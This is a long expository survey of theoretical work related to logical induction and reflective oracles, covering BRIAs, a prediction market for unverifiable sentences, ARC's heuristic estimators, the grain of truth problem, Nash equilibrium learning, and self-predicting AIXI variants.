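The paper's main result for game theorists is a folk theorem, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible. A player's maximin payoff is the most that player can guarantee with a definite choice, whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0 to 3, this is 1, because a player who defects never gets less. The theorem concerns two BRIAs that play the same game repeatedly. For any mix of joint actions that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are BRIAs whose long-run play comes arbitrarily close to that mix. Conversely, any BRIA whose class of hypotheses includes the simplest ones earns at least its maximin payoff on average in the long run.

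Mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 2, so two BRIAs can cooperate in nearly every round, even though a BRIA aims only at its current reward and defection always earns more in the current round. The proof depends on when the players test their hypotheses. Suppose both players always estimate 1.5. In 90% of rounds, they cooperate and test nothing. In the other 10%, one player tests hypotheses that promise more than 1.5 while the other defects, which is the most damaging reply. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 2.5 earns only 1 per test, so its record falls by 1.5 each time and the player can keep rejecting it. Both players earn at least 1.8 on average, so an estimate of 1.5 is not too high.

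Unlike BRIAs, learners that minimise regret always end up defecting in this game. So do learners that use fictitious play, in which each player makes the best reply to the other's past behaviour. The theorem shows a way for players to cooperate without reading each other's code, which FairBot has to do.

The theorem is weak as a prediction of how learners will behave. In the proof, the players use shared randomness to coordinate their tests, so that neither tests a hypothesis recommending defection while its opponent is cooperating. The theorem shows that such BRIAs exist, but not that two BRIAs built separately from auctions would come to cooperate. It also allows outcomes very close to mutual defection. The paper asks whether the frequencies of play converge to Nash equilibria, but the cooperating pair already shows that they don't have to.

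The theory of BRIAs draws on logical induction in its design. Both theories define rationality by what efficient programs can't do to the agent, limit each program's influence by its wealth, and guarantee good behaviour only in the long run. But none of the paper's proofs uses a theorem about logical inductors. The only direct link is a conjecture by Oesterheld and colleagues that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that makes some choices pseudorandomly. They present the theory as a contribution to decision theory and game theory and state no AI-safety motive. The paper appeared at the 2023 conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, which had published the short version of the logical induction paper in 2017.

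### Betting on what nobody can settle

An ordinary prediction market needs a date or an event that settles each bet. A share in "Bob will die" can pay a dollar when he dies. A share in "Bob is immortal" can pay its dollar at once, provided the holder returns it if Bob dies. Neither arrangement works for "there are infinitely many twin primes" (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), because no finite search for pairs can confirm or refute the statement.

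Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, both in computer science at the University of Warwick, designed a market for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024). They call logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, but object that it depends on a particular set of axioms and cannot explain why anyone should trust them. They want to be able to say that people trust a mathematical theory because it makes money on the market. They also object that logical induction does not extend easily to questions outside formal logic.

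Their other objection is that logical induction ignores the meaning of "some" and "every", and so does not capture how "some number has property P" relates to "7 has property P". This is slightly overstated, because the axioms prove that the second statement implies the first, so in the limit a logical inductor prices the first at least as high as the second. But the price of the general statement need not be the limit of the prices of longer and longer finite versions ("0 or 1 has P", "0, 1 or 2 has P"), as it would be in ordinary probability theory.

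The new market uses a game devised by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A Verifier tries to show that a sentence is true, and a Falsifier tries to show that it is false. When the sentence begins with "some number", the Verifier names candidates, and when it begins with "every number", the Falsifier names challenges. They continue until they reach a statement that a computer can check. Whoever holds a share in a sentence can play the game as Verifier and receives a dollar for winning. For the twin prime conjecture, the Falsifier names some numbers and the Verifier must produce a pair of twin primes above each one.

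As in logical induction, traders are polynomial-time programs with limited budgets, but they also play the game themselves. They submit separate orders for each sentence, so setting a price only requires finding where supply meets demand. To show that no trader can exploit this market, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh merge all the traders into one, as *Logical Induction* does. At the market price, the merged trader holds as many shares in each sentence as in its negation, so it wins exactly as many games as it loses.

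They then prove that every price converges, and that it converges to a dollar if the Verifier has a winning strategy that a computer can carry out. If there are infinitely many twin primes, the Verifier can win by searching upwards until it finds a pair, so the price converges to a dollar even if no one can ever prove the conjecture. The price of "the axioms of arithmetic are consistent" also converges to a dollar if the axioms are consistent, whereas a logical inductor's price for that sentence converges to less than a dollar.

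In return, the market loses some of a logical inductor's guarantees. Its limiting prices do not form a probability distribution in the usual sense. Some true sentences have no computable winning strategy, and the theorem does not determine the limits of their prices. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that no computable scheme for valuing shares can converge to the truth on every sentence if sentences can contain four alternating layers of "some" and "every".

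### Why ARC wanted something other than a logical inductor

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a conjecture that they cannot prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, take the twin prime conjecture as their main example. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If nothing suggests that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related, one can multiply their probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This number grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many pairs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this multiplication the presumption of independence.

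Such an estimate can always be revised. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but noticing that one number in each pair is even overturns that prediction. For twin primes, all known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

Christiano and colleagues ask for a program that can follow reasoning of this kind, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it, and gives a best guess in light of those arguments. They list six properties it should have:

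- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- A proof that a quantity is at least zero keeps its estimate from being negative.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

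They know of no estimator with all six properties, and even tiny problems are difficult. One example is a logical circuit with three random input bits. Treating every step as independent gives a 47% chance that the circuit outputs 1, but the true chance is 25% because two of the steps share an input.

A logical inductor would not assign the twin prime conjecture a higher probability just because it was shown the argument above. It would give weight to such arguments only after they had predicted well in other cases. Christiano and colleagues, who remark that the same is true of human mathematicians, aim to write down the rules of the reasoning that people have learned to trust, whereas logical induction describes a way of learning to trust it.

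They also want estimates that explain a circuit's behavior. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1, but it doesn't explain why. They call reasoning from samples like this inductive, and hope to find an estimator that works more like a proof, by following the structure of the circuit. David Corfield's comment on Yuan's article raised a similar concern.

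The decision by Paul Christiano and colleagues to set logical induction aside is informative about its limits, because they knew it well and had no prejudice against MIRI's methods. Christiano is an author of both the reflective oracle paper and the paper on Löbian cooperation. Their objection concerns what logical inductors are for and does not question the theorems. They even suggest that work on inductive reasoning could help set standards for judging a heuristic estimator. They say their primary interest is in using heuristic arguments to reason about neural networks.

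Two later works continue the project. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), by Eric Neyman, has a chapter on estimators of this kind. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. Logical inductors have a similar property, since their prices come to match their own expectations of later prices. However, the paper is about deductive reasoning, which it distinguishes from the inductive reasoning of a logical inductor. ARC again listed possible uses in understanding neural networks when it announced the paper.

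### How many extensions come from outside AI safety

The searches found no extension that uses an earlier theorem in its own proofs. The proofs about BRIAs and about the Warwick market would stand even if nobody had proved that logical inductors exist. Two papers count as extensions if it is enough to adapt the criterion or the structure of its proof, and at most one of them has no author linked to AI safety. Demski's position at MIRI links the BRIA paper to the field. In the Warwick paper, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh list only their university as an affiliation and give prediction markets, logic and the philosophy of mathematics as their motives. However, they cite an ARC report on AI alignment and a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and the paper does not mention who funded it, so they may have ties to AI safety that it does not show.

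Other works discuss logical induction without building on it. ARCHES suggests improving it to obtain a predictive theory of reasoners with limited computing power. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

These counts come from six searches of the preprint server arXiv, two of them for titles already known, and two web searches for titles. Only one search focused on papers from 2024 onwards, and it returned four, at least two of which mention logical induction. None of the searches used a citation index or covered logic, statistics and economics separately, so they could easily have missed an extension in one of those fields.

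## How reflective oracles work and the problem in game theory they address

Reflective oracles address a problem that arises when a computation depends on someone's prediction of it, whereas logical inductors estimate the outputs of computations that would take too long to run. In Matching Pennies, one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match, so two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other correctly. The game theorist Ken Binmore described this difficulty in 1987, observing that a universal machine can predict opponents whose design it knows, but cannot do so perfectly while taking part in the same game.

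The same argument shows that no general method of prediction can work if programs can consult it. Given such a method, one could write a program that looks up its own predicted output and then outputs the opposite. Logicians call this kind of argument diagonalization, and Turing's result about halting uses it.

### Questions about probabilities

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by allowing both programs and predictions to be random. A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine that can flip coins, with any rational probability of heads, and can consult an oracle. The oracle may also answer at random, and its answers are independent across calls, even when the question is the same.

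A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. For machines that always output 0 or 1, an oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, at random if necessary.

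M may itself query the oracle, so the correct answer can depend on the oracle's own answers. For example, a machine could query the oracle on whether the machine itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. An oracle that always answered 1 would be wrong, because the machine would always output 0, and one that always answered 0 would be wrong because the machine would always output 1. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, the threshold at which either answer is allowed.

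A machine cannot contradict a reflective oracle by asking it the same question repeatedly. If a machine asks twice whether it outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0, the oracle answers 1 about 29% of the time. The probability that both answers are 0 is then about 0.71 × 0.71, which again puts the machine at the threshold of 1/2. The oracle gives a definite answer at any other threshold. For example, it always answers 1 when asked whether this machine outputs 1 with a probability above 40%.

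Some machines never output anything, so Fallenstein and colleagues also give a stronger definition. The oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with a probability above p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p. Suppose a machine outputs 1 in 40% of runs, outputs 0 in 20% and runs forever in the other 40%. The oracle must answer 1 if p is below 40% and 0 if p is above 80%, but these conditions don't determine its answer if p is from 40% to 80%.

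### Matching Pennies with an oracle

An agent that uses a reflective oracle has a program that simulates what would happen after each of its possible actions, including how any opponents would act. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with payoffs between 0 and 1. It builds a comparison machine that outputs 1 with probability

(expected payoff of action 1 − expected payoff of action 0 + 1) / 2.

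The comparison machine outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes the action that the oracle returns. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may randomize, and either action is optimal. An agent with more than two actions can compare each one in turn with the best so far.

The comparison machine may have to run the opponent's program, but this doesn't start an endless loop, because that program makes only one call to the oracle and so finishes immediately.

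In Matching Pennies, let x be the probability that the first player shows heads, and y the probability that the second does. The first player wins 1 if the coins match, so heads is worth y and tails is worth 1 − y. With heads as action 1, the first player's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2, which equals y. The second player wins if the coins differ, and the same calculation gives 1 − x. The reflectivity rules therefore require the following:

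| If | then |
|---|---|
| y is above 1/2 | the first player always shows heads (x = 1) |
| y is below 1/2 | the first player always shows tails (x = 0) |
| x is above 1/2 | the second player always shows tails (y = 0) |
| x is below 1/2 | the second player always shows heads (y = 1) |

If x were above 1/2, y would be 0, so x would have to be 0. If x were below 1/2, y would be 1, so x would have to be 1. Therefore x must be 1/2, and y must also be 1/2, because any other value would force x to 0 or 1. This is the game's Nash equilibrium. All the randomness in the players' choices comes from the oracle, because neither player's decision program flips a coin.

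The philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard anticipated this explanation of mixed strategies when they argued that a rational choice should still look best to someone who has learned that they are about to make it. In Matching Pennies against a perfect predictor, a player who learns that they will show heads wants to switch, but a player who learns that they will flip a coin has no reason to.

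The same agents defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Dividing the payoffs of 0 to 3 by three puts them in the required range of 0 to 1, and defecting is then worth 1/3 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The comparison machine favours defection with probability 2/3, so the oracle's answer is always to defect. Reflective oracles therefore explain how players can reach the equilibria of classical game theory, but they don't produce the cooperation that FairBots achieve with each other.

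Many games have several equilibria. If two drivers each earn 1 when they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, they can both choose left, both choose right, or both choose at random with equal probability. Each equilibrium corresponds to a different reflective oracle. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the drivers will reach, but they always reach the same one because they consult the same oracle.

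### Why such an oracle exists

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues look for two infinite lists of numbers. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other gives the probability that each machine outputs 1. They start from arbitrary lists and define which revisions are acceptable:

- The revised answer to (M, p) is 1 if M's listed probability is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If it equals p, any probability from 0 to 1 is acceptable.
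- The revised probability for a machine follows from its next step. If the machine flips a fair coin, for example, its probability is the average of the probabilities for its two possible continuations. If it calls the oracle, the listed answer to that query supplies the weights.

A reflective oracle is a pair of lists that counts as an acceptable revision of itself. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. Nash used the finite-dimensional version in 1950 to prove that games have equilibria. The theorem requires the set of acceptable revisions to have no gaps, which is why the oracle must be allowed to randomize. If it could only answer 0 or 1 at the threshold, there would be a gap between the two, and the oracle would have no consistent answer for the machine that contradicts the oracle's prediction about it.

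For a finite set of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof that constructs a game. If the set contains n queries and each machine makes at most B oracle calls, all using queries from the set, the game has n(2B + 1) players. Every Nash equilibrium of the game gives answers that satisfy the rules.

Representing the self-contradicting machine as a game requires three players. The main player represents the oracle's answer, and its probability of playing 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1. It earns 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it earns 1 if the second player plays 0, and nothing otherwise. The third player competes with the second in a variant of Matching Pennies, which forces the second to play 1 as often as the main player does. In the only equilibrium, the main player plays 1 half the time. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore calculate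 small reflective oracles.

### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point proof that an oracle exists for all queries does not show how to find one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that one reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answers, though with no known bound on how long this takes.

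Their program lists all queries and builds a table of answers. At stage k, the table gives each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 1/2^k. At stage 3, for example, there are three queries with nine possible values each, or 729 possible tables. The program runs the machines in the queries for k steps and rejects any table that already violates the reflectivity rules. It tries to extend a surviving table to the next stage, with finer probabilities and one more query. If no extension works, it goes back and tries another table.

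Because a reflective oracle exists, the search can always continue along some path. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program changes its choice of table at each stage only finitely many times. The answer to every query therefore converges, but in general nobody can tell whether the current table is final.

A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs output, but its answers need not reveal whether a program halts. Suppose a machine runs a program P and outputs 1 if P ever halts, and we ask the oracle whether the machine outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2. If P halts, the oracle must answer 1. If P never halts, the machine outputs nothing and the oracle may give any answer, including 1, so an answer of 1 doesn't show whether P halts.

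Leike and colleagues prove that no cleverer method of questioning works with every reflective oracle. If one did, it would work with the limit-computable oracle, and machines using that oracle could decide halting. They could then determine where the oracle's approximations settle, and so calculate its answer probabilities to any precision. One could build a machine that calculates, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a query about the machine itself, and then outputs the answer the oracle is less likely to give. The machine's output would be definite, so the oracle would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty. An accuracy of 1/3 is enough to distinguish these cases, so the machine would always make the oracle's answer wrong, which is impossible. The self-contradicting machine described earlier avoids this problem because it receives only a random answer, not the underlying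 probability.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

So far, the players have known the game and each other's programs. Game theorists have long asked whether players who lack this knowledge would learn to play a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) gave the best-known positive answer in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. They consider players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees everyone's past moves, and starts with a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be using. Players update these beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose what is best given them.

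In their 1990 working paper of the same title, Kalai and Lehrer require that the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that no player has ruled out the opponent's actual strategy. The players will then come to predict the future of the game accurately and, in the long run, play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Kalai and Lehrer also conclude that if players are unsure of their opponents' payoffs and start from an equilibrium suited to that uncertainty, they end up playing an equilibrium of the actual game, as if they had known all the payoffs.

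Even a tiny grain of truth is enough for play to approach equilibrium. Suppose a player gives probability 1/1000 to the opponent's actual strategy. The player then assigns any course of play at least a thousandth of its true probability. If the player's forecasts stayed inaccurate forever, the ratio of assigned to true probability would fall towards zero. It can't fall below 1/1000, so the forecasts must become accurate. A player who forecasts well and replies optimally to the forecasts plays close to a best reply. When every player does this, play is close to equilibrium.

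The condition is hard to meet for all players at once because each player's beliefs must cover the others' strategies, which are themselves best replies to beliefs of the same kind. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about strategies in that class.

One small class that works is the set of "grim" strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. One of them never defects first. Whatever a player believes about which grim strategy the opponent is using, the best reply is also a grim strategy. For example, a player who is nearly sure that the opponent will defect in round 10 should defect in round 9. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect forever after some round.

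Adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks the property. A player who has defected and met with retaliation may now want to try cooperating again, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this.

Larger classes tend to fail because the best reply to uncertainty over a class usually takes more computing power than any strategy in it. If players consider all computable strategies, for instance, the best reply is generally not computable, so their opponents' beliefs leave it out. Allowing all strategies doesn't help either, because there are uncountably many and no probability distribution can give each a positive probability.

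### The impossibility results

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that several natural requirements on a class of strategies conflict. His result applies to repeated games like Matching Pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player who commits to a definite action can guarantee less than the opponent could hold them to. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, lists four requirements that no class can meet together:

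- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class includes simple modifications of its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- **Purity:** for every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomizing strategy gives at least some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly optimal reply in the class.

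The conflict is easiest to see in Matching Pennies when the player trying to match has a deterministic, nearly optimal reply. Caution and symmetry imply that the class includes an opponent who works out each of the player's moves and does the opposite, winning every round. A player who learned to predict this opponent would start to win, so a strategy that keeps losing cannot be nearly optimal.

*Impossibility of predicting*, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001), describes very simple games in which players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs in these games include small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. A rational player randomizes only when two actions are worth exactly the same, and the random amounts give such a tie probability zero. In Matching Pennies, both players would therefore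 choose heads or tails without randomizing. If they also predicted each other correctly, each would choose the winning reply, which is impossible because only one of them can win.

### The class that reflective oracles make possible

Marcus Hutter, who supervised Leike's thesis at the Australian National University, listed the grain of truth problem as an open question in 2009. Leike and colleagues solve it by fixing one reflective oracle and taking all strategies that a probabilistic machine can compute with that oracle. This class contains every computable strategy, including tit for tat, and also the best replies to beliefs about the class.

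First, the oracle turns every machine into a usable strategy. A complete list of machines includes some that never choose an action, and no general test can filter them out. Querying the oracle about a machine at successive thresholds, with each query halving the remaining range, gives a probability for each action. These probabilities add up to 1 even if the machine runs forever.

Second, the class contains its own Bayesian forecasts. A player's forecast is an average of the forecasts of all machines on the list, weighted by the player's current beliefs. An oracle machine can approximate this average from below by adding the machines' contributions one at a time, and the oracle supplies any missing probability.

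Third, an oracle machine can find the best reply to any forecast in the class. It uses the comparison machine from Matching Pennies, with the value of all future rewards in place of a single payoff. Later rewards count for less, so the machine can calculate the total to any accuracy by looking far enough ahead. It could never confirm by calculation alone that two actions are exactly equal in value, but the oracle settles such ties by randomizing.

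Nachbar's result does not apply to the class because the class violates purity. If all machines are numbered, the class contains a strategy that in round t queries the oracle about what machine t would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has a number, and in the round with that number it takes an action to which the new strategy gives probability zero. So no deterministic strategy in the class can replace the new one in every round.

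The answer to Foster and Young is less complete, because their random changes almost always produce payoffs that no program can compute, and the class doesn't cover such games. Leike adds that the oracle can make the expected values of two actions exactly equal through the probabilities it assigns to machines that never halt. Foster and Young's argument rules out such ties. Both theorems therefore hold, but a game theorist who allows arbitrary real payoffs can still object that the solution leaves out almost all games.

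Leike's thesis credits Taylor and Fallenstein with the idea of reflective oracles, which they developed from ideas by Christiano. Fallenstein also sketched the proof of limit computability, which Leike completed, and Leike describes the rest of the chapter as his own work apart from minor editing. He published with MIRI staff and thanks MIRI for supporting his workshops and travel, so he was not an outside researcher. But the problem he solved came from economics rather than AI safety.

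### When players do not know the game

Leike and colleagues inferred directly from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that play converges when the players know the game they are repeating. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) later found that this part was not fully correct and supplied a proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The main result of the 2016 paper concerns players who must also learn the rules and payoffs, and who may not even know that there are other players.

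In this setting, a grain of truth is not enough. Suppose two players repeat Matching Pennies without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always showing heads. The second could also win every round by learning the pattern. Yet both may be acting optimally on their beliefs, if each thinks that any departure from their routine would very probably lead to zero reward forever. They therefore never test or correct this belief. Leike calls such beliefs dogmatic. They cannot arise in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, where players know the payoffs and so know that this cannot happen.

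Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that adds exploration. The player draws a hypothesis about the environment at random, weighted by current beliefs, and acts as if it were true for many rounds before updating those beliefs and drawing again. Because later rounds count less, each stretch must be long enough to include nearly all the discounted reward. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, for example, the first 459 rounds carry 99% of the total weight. A player with dogmatic beliefs will sometimes draw a hypothesis under which departing from the routine is safe, act on it, and discover that nothing terrible happens.

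The theorem covers any computable game with any finite number of players, whether their interests coincide or conflict. If all the players use Thompson sampling over the oracle class, the probability that a given player is within any fixed margin of a best reply, however small, converges to 1. The strategies are limit computable. In Matching Pennies, both players end up choosing heads about half the time, because a predictable pattern would let the opponent win more than half the rounds, leaving the losing player far from a best reply.

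A player who has done permanent damage early on can still satisfy the theorem's conclusion, which compares the player's prospects only with the best still available. Players learn only about situations that arise, and may respond badly in others. Two Thompson samplers in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may not learn to cooperate, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their initial beliefs and on chance. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long convergence takes. Leike and colleagues call the solution purely theoretical, though they hope its computable approximations will suggest practical methods.

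This theorem and the result on Matching Pennies assume that all players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify when the players are people. They suggest it may be more reasonable for players who partly cooperate, such as members of a common culture. Classical game theory has a similar gap, since it usually assumes that players expect the same equilibrium without explaining how they come to expect it.

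## Later work that uses reflective oracles

Later authors have used theorems about reflective oracles in their proofs, but no known paper uses theorems about logical induction this way. Most of these authors work on Marcus Hutter's theory of idealised learning agents rather than on game theory.

### A correction to the 2016 paper

Wyeth and colleagues expanded the 2016 conference paper on the grain of truth problem into a full-length version, dated September 2024 and posted in August 2025, and corrected a claim about Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Leike and colleagues had suggested that reflective oracles satisfy the theorem's conditions, but they gave no proof and did not explicitly construct the class of strategies that a proof would need. They proved convergence only for Thompson samplers, which experiment at random, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players always do what looks best to them. Leike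 and colleagues also claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which the theorem doesn't require.

The missing proof depends on finding suitable beliefs for the players. A single randomizing strategy can represent a player's uncertainty about an opponent. For example, a player who thinks the opponent either always shows heads or always shows tails, with equal probability, makes the same forecasts as someone facing an opponent who flips a coin once and repeats the result forever. Wyeth and colleagues need such a belief that gives some weight to every strategy in the oracle class. The belief must also belong to the class, so that an oracle machine can work out the best reply to it.

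A weighted average of all the strategies has both properties if a program can calculate the weights and they add up to 1. Solomonoff's theory of prediction, however, gives more weight to strategies with shorter programs, and a program can only approximate those weights from below. A forecast is the probability of the moves so far followed by the next one, divided by the probability of the moves so far. When a program can only approximate the divisor from below, the estimated forecast can fall as well as rise, and the usual method of drawing a move at random no longer works. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that queries the oracle about its own forecasts and uses the answers to calculate the divisor. The program never runs itself, so it doesn't get caught in a loop.

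With these beliefs, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to any computable repeated game. With probability 1, play eventually gets arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up showing heads about half the time.

This is surprising because a player who maximizes expected payoff never has to randomize. If heads and tails are equally good, always choosing heads is also optimal. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the deterministic best replies may lie outside the class of strategies the players consider possible. The best replies inside the class rely on the oracle to break ties, and it may do so at random.

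Wyeth and colleagues also extend the original result on Nash equilibria, which covered only one-shot games, to games that go on forever. Each player's program works out the best reply to opponents whose programs are doing the same. The resulting strategies are best replies even after moves that no player would make, a stronger property that game theorists call subgame perfection.

The 2016 theorem about players who don't know the game still holds, but its conditions must be stated more carefully. If the weights of a Thompson sampler's hypotheses add up to less than 1, the sampler can fail to draw a hypothesis, leaving the player stuck. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require weights that add up to exactly 1 and that a program can calculate to any accuracy. They also use an oracle that can supply missing probabilities for the game's observations and rewards as well as for the players' actions.

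Someone studied the 2016 proof closely enough to correct it, but the correction didn't come from outsiders. Leike and Taylor were correcting their own paper, and Hutter had supervised the thesis that contains much of the same material. Wyeth, at the University of Waterloo, had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of the effective altruism movement and funds a lot of AI safety research. The question is independent of AI safety, and the paper presents it as a core problem of game theory without giving a safety motive.

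### The objection to a shared oracle

All of these convergence results assume that the players consult the same oracle. Suppose one of the two drivers choosing a side of the road consulted an oracle on which both choose left, and the other consulted one on which both choose right. Each would confidently but wrongly predict the other's choice, and they would crash.

Reflective oracles can differ in much more than their choice of equilibrium. An oracle may give arbitrary answers about programs that never halt, and those answers can encode almost any information. Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability distribution over sequences, however far from computable, is computable with some reflective oracle. Two players with separately chosen oracles could therefore have very different strategies available.

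Wyeth and colleagues think it "at least distantly plausible" that people's beliefs about each other contain a grain of truth, since some reflective oracles are limit computable. People also have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning must stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one model of how it stops. But Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that everyone uses the same oracle. Limited computing power would not explain why everyone's reasoning stops at the same answer.

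Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a player with private beliefs to start with an equilibrium strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, for instance, someone who has noticed that the opponent usually plays rock might sensibly play paper instead of randomizing. Their theorem explains how such players could reach an equilibrium by learning, but it assumes that they share an oracle. A game theorist who doubts that players would coordinate on an equilibrium has equal reason to doubt this assumption, which limits the theorem's use in game theory.

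The assumption is easier to accept when a single agent uses the oracle to predict both itself and its environment. Wyeth and colleagues then expect convergence even if the real environment does not use an oracle, as long as it is in the class of environments the agent considers.

### Agents that predict themselves

Hutter's theory centres on AIXI, an idealised agent he introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it does not consider environments that contain another AIXI. In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to define a version of AIXI that can consider such environments.

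Catt and colleagues, including Hutter, proposed a variant called Self-AIXI in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour and picks the next action that would be best if it then behaved as predicted, instead of searching for the best long-term plan. This is relevant to machine learning because many practical systems do something similar. They run a computationally intensive search over future actions, train a model to imitate the result, and use the model to guide later searches.

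Self-AIXI could in principle learn to act as well as AIXI. At first, it plans only one step ahead. As it observes its own choices, it learns to predict that it will plan this way. Planning one more step on top of that prediction amounts to planning two steps ahead, and repeating the process extends this to three steps and beyond.

The argument needs a grain of truth about the agent itself, meaning that the agent's forecast must give some weight to its actual strategy, but that strategy depends on the forecast. Catt and colleagues assumed a class of strategies with this property without constructing one. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. They also found that one formula in the 2023 paper fails to update the agent's beliefs on its latest action, and they think this was probably a slip.

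Catt and colleagues' argument also requires that an unexpected action not leave the agent much further from optimal behaviour than the actions it expects to take. They conjectured that all reasonable classes of hypotheses meet this condition, except perhaps some exotic ones. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) disproved the conjecture in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They show that an agent which always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to learn the best behaviour, even when it weights hypotheses by simplicity as AIXI does. Their counterexample uses a computable environment, a particular choice of programming language for measuring simplicity, and dogmatic beliefs like those of the Matching Pennies players who never test their fear of zero reward. Wyeth argued for the same conclusion at about the same time, without a full proof, on the Alignment Forum, a website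 for AI safety research.

No choice of oracle removes this counterexample. Reflective oracles give Self-AIXI a consistent way to predict itself, but they don't ensure that it acts well. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by having the agent plan further ahead as time passes.

### A new oracle for learning agents

The counterexample is a small part of a long paper about AI systems that learn alongside one another. Most current methods of learning from reward assume that the environment's behaviour stays the same. But if the environment contains other learners, it changes as they learn, so strategies that once worked may stop working. Meulemans and colleagues want agents that predict how the others will change, which includes predicting how the others will predict them.

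Their agents also treat themselves as part of the world. AIXI models its environment as one program and treats its own strategy as separate. The new agents consider whole "universes", meaning single programs that generate both the agent's actions and everything it observes. The agent can then use what it learns about itself as evidence about others.

This changes the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues described compare actions while holding the other player's choice fixed, so they defect. An agent in the new framework can reason that its copy will choose as it does, so with the payoffs used earlier, it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. The agents need not be exact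 copies. If two programs share most of their code, describing them together takes far fewer bits than describing them separately. Two near-identical 1,000-bit programs, for example, might need only 1,050 bits together. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives extra weight to universes with similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind that holds for any oracle.

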